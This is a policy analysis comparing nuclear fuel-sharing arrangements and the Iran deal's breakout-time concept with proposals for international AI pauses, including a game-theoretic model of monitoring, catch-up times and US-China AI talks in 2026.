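**Urenco.** Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s, mainly to share the cost of developing centrifuges. A committee of the three governments controls exports, secrecy and safeguards, while managers run the business. From 1993 Urenco designed its plants in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and did its research in Germany. A country that left could keep running the plant on its soil but would struggle to make centrifuges for a new one. The experts thought an arrangement like this could make breakout by one partner "extremely difficult".

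The plants are so large that the obstacles to breakout are political and industrial. In 2005 the three plants had a combined capacity of 6 million separative work units (SWU) a year. A plant of average size could make a significant quantity from natural uranium in less than a day if its operators could rearrange the cascades. Joint ownership doesn't lengthen that time, but the foreign partners would know almost at once, and the host would lose its customers and its supply of new machines.

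Urenco's worst failure was the leak of its centrifuge designs to Pakistan. From 1972 Khan worked in Amsterdam for an engineering firm that served Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch and Germans were exchanging designs, and in 1974 he helped translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with drawings and lists of suppliers. Pakistan used them to build its enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, whose IR-1 centrifuge descends from an early Dutch model. Urenco posed little risk of breakout by its three member countries, but it shortened the path to a bomb for two countries outside it.

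Eurodif's members paid for a single plant in France and received enriched uranium in proportion to their investment, but only France knew how the equipment worked. The IAEA experts preferred this model for partners without enrichment technology of their own, but it makes the other members depend on the host, even to judge whether a new technology is worth paying for.

Under the Shah, Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif in 1975 and lent $1 billion towards its enrichment plant. The revolutionary government cancelled most of the nuclear programme after 1979 and stopped paying. It later asked for its enriched uranium, but France refused to deliver it, and the two governments settled their financial dispute in 1991. The experts described Iran as a member that, like Italy, couldn't use its share of the output and got most of its investment back. Eurodif didn't give Iran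 access to enrichment technology, but Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as proof that they can't rely on a plant abroad, and it gave them their best argument for building Natanz.

Russia opened the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in 2007. Foreign shareholders can buy its output but get no access to the centrifuges. Russia also keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there for IAEA members that lose their supply for political reasons. In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine, one of the centre's shareholders. A country that fears Russia would gain little from either the shares or the reserve.

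The IAEA owns a fuel bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas, stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The bank opened in October 2019. Donors gave $150 million, which the IAEA says is enough to build and run it for at least 20 years. Kazakhstan's national uranium company supplied part of the stock and had it enriched in Russia, according to *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* in The Astana Times.

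The stock would fill the core of one large reactor, or refuel it for about three years. A country with ten such reactors would use up the stock in about four months, and would still need a manufacturer to turn the gas into fuel rods. A country can buy from the bank only if it has lost its supply in exceptional circumstances, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and has no unresolved safeguards issue before the IAEA's board.

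The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which hosts the IAEA's fuel bank, said nobody has requested fuel since the bank opened (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). An IAEA team found the bank safe and secure in September 2025, according to the plant's *Mission complete* (2025). An emergency reserve can go unused without having failed, but no government is known to have dropped plans for an enrichment plant because of this one.

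Kazakhstan was a sensible host because it has no enrichment plant. The gas contains about 61 tonnes of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, that would be enough feed for about 80 bombs, but only a country with centrifuges could enrich it further.

### Why countries with enrichment plans declined

Most buyers could already get fuel reliably, so they didn't need these guarantees. In 2004 the world's enrichment plants could produce about 50 million separative work units (SWU) a year, and customers needed only 38 million. One Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries within two years. The few governments that did worry about a political cut-off had reasons to distrust the guarantees, because the same few countries supplied most of the fuel, many of them kept a right to approve its use, and the IAEA's guarantee needed the consent of a board of 35 governments.

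Governments also objected to losing a right. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country without a full-scale working plant. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa thought this would add a second division between haves and have-nots to the one in the NPT. The IAEA experts concluded that a binding rule would change the bargain in Article IV, and that non-nuclear states would probably accept one only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers took further steps towards disarmament. They recommended voluntary schemes in which a country would give up sensitive plants at least for as long as its supply contract lasted, but the fuel bank that the IAEA eventually built doesn't require this.

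A government that wants enrichment as a hedge isn't short of fuel, so it doesn't need a fuel guarantee. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country that did agree to forgo enrichment. It renounced both enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and later gave money to the fuel bank. But it had no enrichment programme to lose and wanted American cooperation for its first reactors. Fuel guarantees may have helped keep other countries from starting enrichment, though it is hard to know how many would otherwise have done so.

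### A consortium for Iran, and terms for Saudi Arabia

In 2005, Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil, but Iran insisted on continuing to enrich at home. In the spring of 2025, American negotiators proposed a regional enrichment consortium that might include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to press reports, the proposal would have let Iran enrich uranium to a low level until the consortium could supply it. Iran was willing to have partners but wanted the plant on its own territory. Israel attacked before the two sides had settled the question. In February 2026, Iranian officials said they would consider a consortium if Washington recognised their right to enrich, but war broke out again that month, and Iran has since refused to suspend enrichment.

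The dispute over location involved security as well as pride. A plant that fuelled even one large power reactor would need a capacity of at least 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, about 20 times what the 2015 deal allowed. If Iran seized a plant of that size, it could in theory make a significant quantity from natural uranium in about 17 days, or from reactor-grade uranium in about six. Foreign staff would see the seizure immediately, but other governments would have only days to respond.

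Iran also knows how to build centrifuges, so Eurodif's main advantage wouldn't apply. The IAEA experts warned that a declared plant can make a secret one harder to detect, because both need the same engineers and suppliers and leave the same traces of uranium. A consortium plant abroad would lengthen Iran's breakout time only if Iran also gave up its own centrifuges and enriched uranium.

Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, but unlike the United Arab Emirates, it has refused to renounce enrichment. In 2023, American and Israeli officials reportedly discussed an American-run enrichment plant on Saudi soil. The United States and Saudi Arabia announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement. Documents that the Trump administration sent to Congress left open the possibility of Saudi enrichment under extra bilateral safeguards, without requiring the Additional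 Protocol. The United Arab Emirates' 2009 agreement with the United States lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones, so a concession to Saudi Arabia could spread to the Emirates.

If Americans operated the plant and kept the centrifuges sealed, as Urenco does with its plant in the United States, Saudi Arabia might learn little about making them. But it could still seize the centrifuges while they were running, which would cut its breakout time from years to perhaps weeks unless the operators could disable them first.

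### Joint AI projects

The closest AI counterpart to the 1946 plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. If governments closed their national projects and gave up the chips used for them, their breakout times would lengthen, because each would have to rebuild its project before it could compete.

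An ordinary joint laboratory that ran alongside national projects would have the opposite effect. Its members would share the costs and results, and those that were behind would get closer to the forbidden capability. Proposals for a club of like-minded countries work this way too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a coalition of democracies that could outcompete authoritarian countries across the AI supply chain. The coalition is meant to shift relative progress towards democracies rather than speed up the construction of AI infrastructure overall, but its members would not be offered capability in exchange for restraint.

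Even an exclusive project would have a worse problem with leaks than Urenco did. Khan stole centrifuge designs, and Pakistan then needed years to build and run the machines. Someone who copied a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. Researchers who went home would also know the project's methods, which would shorten their countries' breakout times even if they took no files. A project could copy Eurodif and let most members use the models without learning how to train them, but those members would then depend on the host's goodwill, as Iran did.

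### Guaranteed access to AI

A government could instead promise AI services to countries that agree not to develop dangerous systems. *Introducing Plan A* describes such an offer, in which other countries would follow rules that the United States and China set. In return, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth the AIs produce.

These benefits affect breakout time differently. Access to a model over the internet is like a delivery of reactor fuel, because the customer can use it but doesn't get the means to make it. The customer's breakout time stays about the same, unless it can train its own model on the model's answers. A data centre is more like an enrichment plant. If a country seized one with 100,000 H100s intact and knew how to use them, it could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

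The United States already supplies chips on conditions. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes agreements that combine Saudi and Emirati money with American technology to build large data centres, and a separate programme that lets approved foreign operators import advanced chips if they meet strict rules. The conditions may stop the chips from reaching anyone else, but both arrangements still put more computing power on the host's soil. That shares benefits with the host, and if it affects the host's breakout time at all, it shortens it.

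A promise of AI access would also be harder to guarantee than a promise of fuel, because a provider can cut off an online model in seconds, while a power company can keep several years of fuel in a warehouse. An international reserve of chips and models would make the promise more believable, but it would be more dangerous to store than the uranium in Kazakhstan. That uranium can't become bomb material without a large plant, whereas chips that can run a permitted model can often help train a forbidden one.

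### Data centres in a rival's reach

Plan A calls for destroying new data centres if the agreement collapses. In an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033 because of the added compute. He said that destroying everything built since the deal would return them to roughly where they started.

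Kokotajlo suggests two methods, preferably used together. In the first, chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. In the second, America's new data centres would go in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If one side moved to seize the other's data centre, the staff would probably destroy the chips before losing them. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

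The 1946 consultants chose the opposite arrangement, with plants on each major power's own soil so that nobody would be left behind after a seizure. That design makes breakout times more equal. Plan A is meant to keep them from shrinking, by putting each country's new data centres where it couldn't keep them after a breakdown. If both sides lost those data centres, the United States would still have the larger stock of older chips, and both would keep whatever they had learned about training AI in the meantime. Third-country siting therefore can't make breakout times longer than they were when the deal began, and would probably leave them somewhat shorter.

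It also depends on someone being willing to act. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, pointed out that a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and much of its economy with them. The rival might bet that it wouldn't attack. Kokotajlo wants an attacker to lose a lot, so that nobody uses the threat in a trade dispute, but he concedes that governments might not attack if a race to superintelligence looked probably safe. Both sides would then race with all the compute they had added.

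A critic of the AI Futures Project objected in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan gives governments no way to settle disputes short of destroying each other's chips. Kokotajlo's team replied that the plan would still be better than no agreement, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. The critic then argued that governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The critic added that a country whose economy depended less on AI might gain by destroying everyone's chips, and so have a reason to end a deal that nobody had broken.

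Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than governments with their own interests. Kokotajlo agrees that the hosts would gain power, since they could destroy the data centres too. He expects them to bargain for part-ownership or the right to see what the chips are doing. Mongolia has almost no AI industry, so seizing the chips intact could shorten its breakout time more than anyone else's.

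Davidson would rather ban new data centres and let software improve. If the deal then collapsed, a country that wanted more compute would first have to build a data centre, and the fastest large one so far took about four months. Nobody would have to destroy anything to get that delay. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own plan, because governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget a better algorithm.

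## Agreements between parties with unequal AI breakout times

In September 2026, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, an essay published online proposed an AI pause modelled on the 2015 Iran deal. Governments would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team, starting from the best permitted model, would need to build a dangerous one, rather than decide whether a given model was dangerous in itself. They would then set the ceiling on permitted models low enough that this would take two to three years. The author counts AI as dangerous once it can improve itself on its own or help people carry out biological attacks.

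One proposal is to aim for a breakout time of two to three years to be confident of getting one year, which slow institutions might need to respond. An estimate of three years could turn out to be one, and an estimate of one year could turn out to be four months. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or allowing fewer chips, so a stricter limit on chips could make up for a more capable permitted model. They would also adjust the capability limit later. For example, if someone leaked a better training method, they might order companies to delete their newest permitted models.

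The author's own estimates show that the two-year target would be hard to meet. The leading companies are supposedly one to two years from AI that improves itself unaided, and models that anyone can download are six to eight months behind theirs. Deleting the companies' best models would add only six to eight months, because a violator could start from the public ones. At the current pace, the violator would then need 18 to 32 months. To be sure of two years, regulators would also have to slow the violator by limiting chips and research.

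### How far the Iran comparison holds

The essay describes the Iran deal as keeping Iran a year from a bomb, though the year was only the time needed to produce enough material for one. It also overstates the difference between AI and uranium by claiming that every kilogram of enriched uranium takes the same work. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb, so Iran's breakout time also fell steeply as its stock became more enriched. But physicists can calculate how much enrichment work remains at each step, and nobody can do that for AI.

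AI also speeds up its own development, because better models help with the research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the distance taking about 15 months and the second half about 3. By Gan's formulas, a ceiling that kept a violator a full year from the end would have to stop development about a tenth of the way along. If regulators misjudged the distance and stopped at three-tenths, a violator would need about six months. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but they illustrate why the essay argues for such a large margin.

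The chips already in use are another difficulty because nobody has a complete count of them, whereas inspectors had counted Iran's centrifuges. New chips would be easier to control than new centrifuges. The essay points out that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that it sells about 60 a year for $200 million to $400 million each, whereas specialised centrifuge parts come from several countries. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* estimates that outsiders could detect hidden stocks down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was actively concealing them. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

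A violator could also use others' progress by training a model on a stronger model's answers or copying the stronger model. Without an AI counterpart to the nuclear "significant quantity", regulators might not recognise the threshold until someone had crossed it.

The most important difference is political. The Iran deal limited only Iran's nuclear programme, and the other parties included the five recognised nuclear powers, so Iran would have faced much stronger countries if it had broken out. An AI pause between the United States and China would limit both countries, with each inspecting the other, and China could not count on a stronger coalition to stop an American breakout. The more advanced party's breakout time would therefore matter at least as much as the other party's, and it would probably be shorter.

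### What other researchers have taken from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. These works commonly note that software is harder to detect than uranium, that AI develops faster, that private companies lead the work, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful even when it doesn't supply a policy to copy, because researchers also use it to find terms for analysing strategy, to learn which approaches have failed, and to show that governments have seriously considered drastic measures.

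The September proposal copies a policy, so these differences weaken it more than they weaken most of the work Hatz reviewed. Breakout time remains a useful concept for AI, but the one-year figure was a judgement about Iran, and there is no particular reason to think it is right for AI.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to find any AI proposal unfair if it locks in one country's lead, and a pause that froze each country at its current level would do so. But Stafford and colleagues, who modelled technology races, found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous, so a small lead has risks too. Gan's model quantifies how the size of the lead affects an agreement.

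### How long a lead lasts after the leader stops

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u compares what the follower learns from the leader with what it discovers itself at the moment the leader stops.

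Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with 80 percent of its progress coming from the leader and 20 percent from its own research. Measured in months of the leader's earlier progress, the gap is 6, and each month the follower covers 0.2 through its own research and 0.8 by learning from the leader. Learning closes 0.8/6, or 13 percent, of the gap each month, and u is 4. The catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. A follower relying entirely on its own research at the same initial speed would need only six. The first follower takes longer because it has less to copy as the gap narrows and must rely more on its own slow research.

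Gan calculated the 80 percent as the share that would make two of the AI Futures Project's judgements, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, consistent with each other. The full model, in which research accelerates, puts the share at 81 percent. Epoch AI's measured gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models supports the six-month lead but not the 12-month catch-up time.

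In this scenario, the leading country could pause alone for up to 12 months without being overtaken. If it used the time for safety research, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries paused for two years, the probability would fall to 7 percent. But these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the probability after a two-year joint pause is 79 percent, mostly because the follower eventually completes its development with less safety research.

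### How much monitoring a pause needs

During a joint pause the gap stays the same, but either country might secretly continue. If the follower does, the leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan assumes that monitoring uncovers a violation at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of uncovering it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Once a violation is uncovered, the other country restarts and the race resumes.

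Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how each country values the outcomes. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and full control of the technology is worth another 4. Each country expects half of that 4 unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

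| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Its rival breaks out and it doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Successful cheating gains a country 0.7 compared with pausing, while getting caught costs it 1.5. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if

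m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032 a month. At that minimum, a violation would go undiscovered for 31 months on average, and the chance of discovering it in time would be only 32 percent, but a country weighing the odds would still have no reason to cheat.

The burden of monitoring also has to be small enough for both countries to accept. In the example, that burden is 27 × m for each country. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, at least one country would rather race than accept the monitoring that the agreement needs.

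This standard is much weaker than the one negotiators applied to Iran, whose breakout was supposed to have no chance of success. At Gan's minimum rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent with a 12-month window would require a rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Gan's minimum is therefore enough only against a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes. It offers little protection against one that values control more highly or wrongly believes its rival is already cheating.

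### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling compute every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and crosses the same gap in less time.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed, per month | Can the agreement hold? |
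|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Neither country has broken the agreement by then, and the visible gap between them hasn't changed. As the Iran deal's limits on centrifuges expired, Iran's breakout time would have shortened in a similar way, but Iran would have had to install new machines in view of inspectors.

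The date is sensitive to the inputs. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart or compute doubled every three months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold through month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, after which a breakout couldn't succeed before the scheduled end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start. Gan also considers requiring both countries to do the same safety research during the pause. This makes pausing safer, and so more valuable to them, and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

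Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 gives a catch-up time of about one month. This supports Daniel Kokotajlo's worry about how much closer each country would get to superintelligence as compute accumulated under a deal. It also strengthens the case for Tom Davidson's alternative of banning new data centres. If the countries' compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay at about a year throughout the pause, provided neither side secretly improved its methods.

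The threat to restart also has to be credible. In Gan's example, a country that discovers a violation gets 1.0 from joining the race and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it restarts. But if a race would almost certainly end in catastrophe, waiting might be better even for a country that was about to lose. When Gan uses the scenario's 80 percent risk for a race, the leader's threat isn't credible until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, so the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that persuades its rival that racing is suicidal therefore also gives it a reason to doubt that anyone would respond to cheating.

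### Why closer rivals might find agreement harder

Gan finds that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as the two countries become more alike. In the table, the follower is always six months behind, but how it keeps up varies. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so the first column squares Gan's figures for relative research speed to get relative compute.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Share of its progress learned from the leader | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement can last until |
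|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months | Cannot start |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | Cannot start |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. To deter it, monitoring would have to find violations about 2.7 times as fast as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between these two countries could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

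The follower in the main example is much weaker than China. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would be 2 percent of the American total only if the United States had 100 million, which is half of what the AI Futures Project expects the whole world to have in 2029. China's compute is therefore probably closer to the second or third row, where the agreement lasts less than nine months. But the follower's research speed in the model also reflects its methods and staff, so chip counts alone aren't enough to determine which row fits best.

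Unequal prospects in a race also make agreement harder. If the leader expected to end up with 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower would gain less from an agreement and be more tempted to break it, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 percent it would last until month 2.9, and from about 62 percent it couldn't start. The main example assumes an even split of control, which is hard to believe because a follower with about 2 percent of the leader's compute would probably expect much less than half.

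The leader could offset some of this by giving the follower a benefit for complying. Gan doesn't include such side payments, but they are easy to add. Suppose the leader expects 60 percent of control and provides a benefit worth 0.12 for as long as the follower keeps to the agreement. That is about 6 percent of what the follower would already get from pausing, but it would extend the agreement from month 2.9 to about month 11. The benefit works only if the follower loses it when caught, so access to AI services would work better than a delivery of chips.

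### The weaker party's exposure

All of this concerns how quickly the follower could overtake the leader. The follower also has to worry about a breakout by the leader, which starts closer to the forbidden capability and has more chips. Gan doesn't derive how much time the follower would have to respond. The main example sets it at 12 months throughout the pause.

Gan tests this assumption by letting the leader's breakout speed up as compute grows, and treating it as decisive once the leader has made what would originally have been 12 months of progress. An agreement between a strong leader and a weak follower then lasts until month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Under the same test, an agreement between two countries with equal compute and capability also lasts until month 12.4. The finding that closer rivals do worse therefore depends heavily on holding the leader's side fixed.

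It also depends on the assumption that the leader has lost once the follower overtakes it. In Gan's scenario, the leader would still reach the final stage first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause and drew no response. Overtaking a paused leader would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary advantage, for example in a cyberattack or a war.

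The follower would have much more reason to fear cheating than the leader. Suppose the leader, country A, is 6 months from a forbidden capability, the follower, country B, is 24 months from it, and each needs 4 months to discover that the other is cheating. A would discover B's cheating 20 months before B reached the capability, but B would discover A's cheating only 2 months before A did. Because B would need 24 months to reach the capability itself, restarting its own programme wouldn't help, and it would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or an attack. In Gan's game, a timely discovery restores an evenly matched race whichever country cheated, which overstates the value of discovery to the follower.

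If both countries were 15 months away, each would have 11 months to respond, and both could usefully threaten to restart. This agrees with the earlier result for unbuilt nuclear weapons, where the threat to rebuild restrained both states only if they could rebuild in about the same time. Similar breakout times are still dangerous if both are short. Lengthening the shorter breakout time would therefore help most, which in practice means stricter limits on the country that is ahead. The leader would have to give up more than the follower, and might refuse unless it feared the technology more than it feared its rival.

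Regulators could also freeze the leader and let the follower catch up to the same ceiling, an option the September essay mentions but doesn't favour. That would answer the objection that a pause locks in one country's lead. It would also shorten the follower's breakout time, so the common ceiling would have to be low enough to keep both countries far from danger.

### Terms for ending the agreement

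Gan's result raises the question of how long an agreement should last. Finke recommends five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The size of the lead affects which conditions the parties would want. Finke expects a leader that is far ahead and mainly concerned about the dangers to prefer conditions that track the risk, even if they are harder to verify. By implication, a leader with a small lead would put more weight on conditions that everyone can check, since it has less time to recover from a wrong decision.

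Finke's five years are more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The two proposals also limit different things, since Finke would cap training computation while other progress continued. But the same problem would arise if the parties could keep accumulating chips under that cap. Finke also notes that developers who expect an agreement to end on a fixed date can use the time until then to prepare.

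The notice period could do more damage than the overall length. Finke chose four months so that the parties could stay ahead of a non-member building a large data centre. If a party also had to wait four months before responding to a proven violation, the restart time in Gan's model would increase by four months. The follower's catch-up time would then have to be at least 10.9 months, and the agreement would last only until about month 4. A treaty should therefore let a party respond to a proven violation immediately and require notice only when a party leaves for other reasons.

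Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty is also a warning about unequal terms. It allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that it allowed Britain or the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934, after the limits had lasted more than a decade, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty.

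### What the United States and China have agreed

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had not committed to limiting or slowing AI development. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials also proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of that discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

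After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments said they would set up the channel and hold another dialogue by November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

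Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down.

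The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but it did not say what these would be. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen wrote a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

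None of these steps would help either government detect a breakout. An alert channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it depends on each country reporting its own problems. The exchange of testing methods is closer to the shared safety research in Gan's model, though nobody has proposed to verify it. The rule on military decisions restricts how countries use AI but doesn't limit what they build.

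Meanwhile, the United States is acting alone to slow China down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Gan estimates that a follower 12 months from catching up would need 13.5 months if its own research slowed by a quarter, or 14.9 months if it learned from the leader half as fast. The restrictions could therefore give the United States somewhat more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but they would not protect China against an American one. They also make it easier for China to see any proposed pause as an attempt to keep it behind. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi would meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unfinished business.
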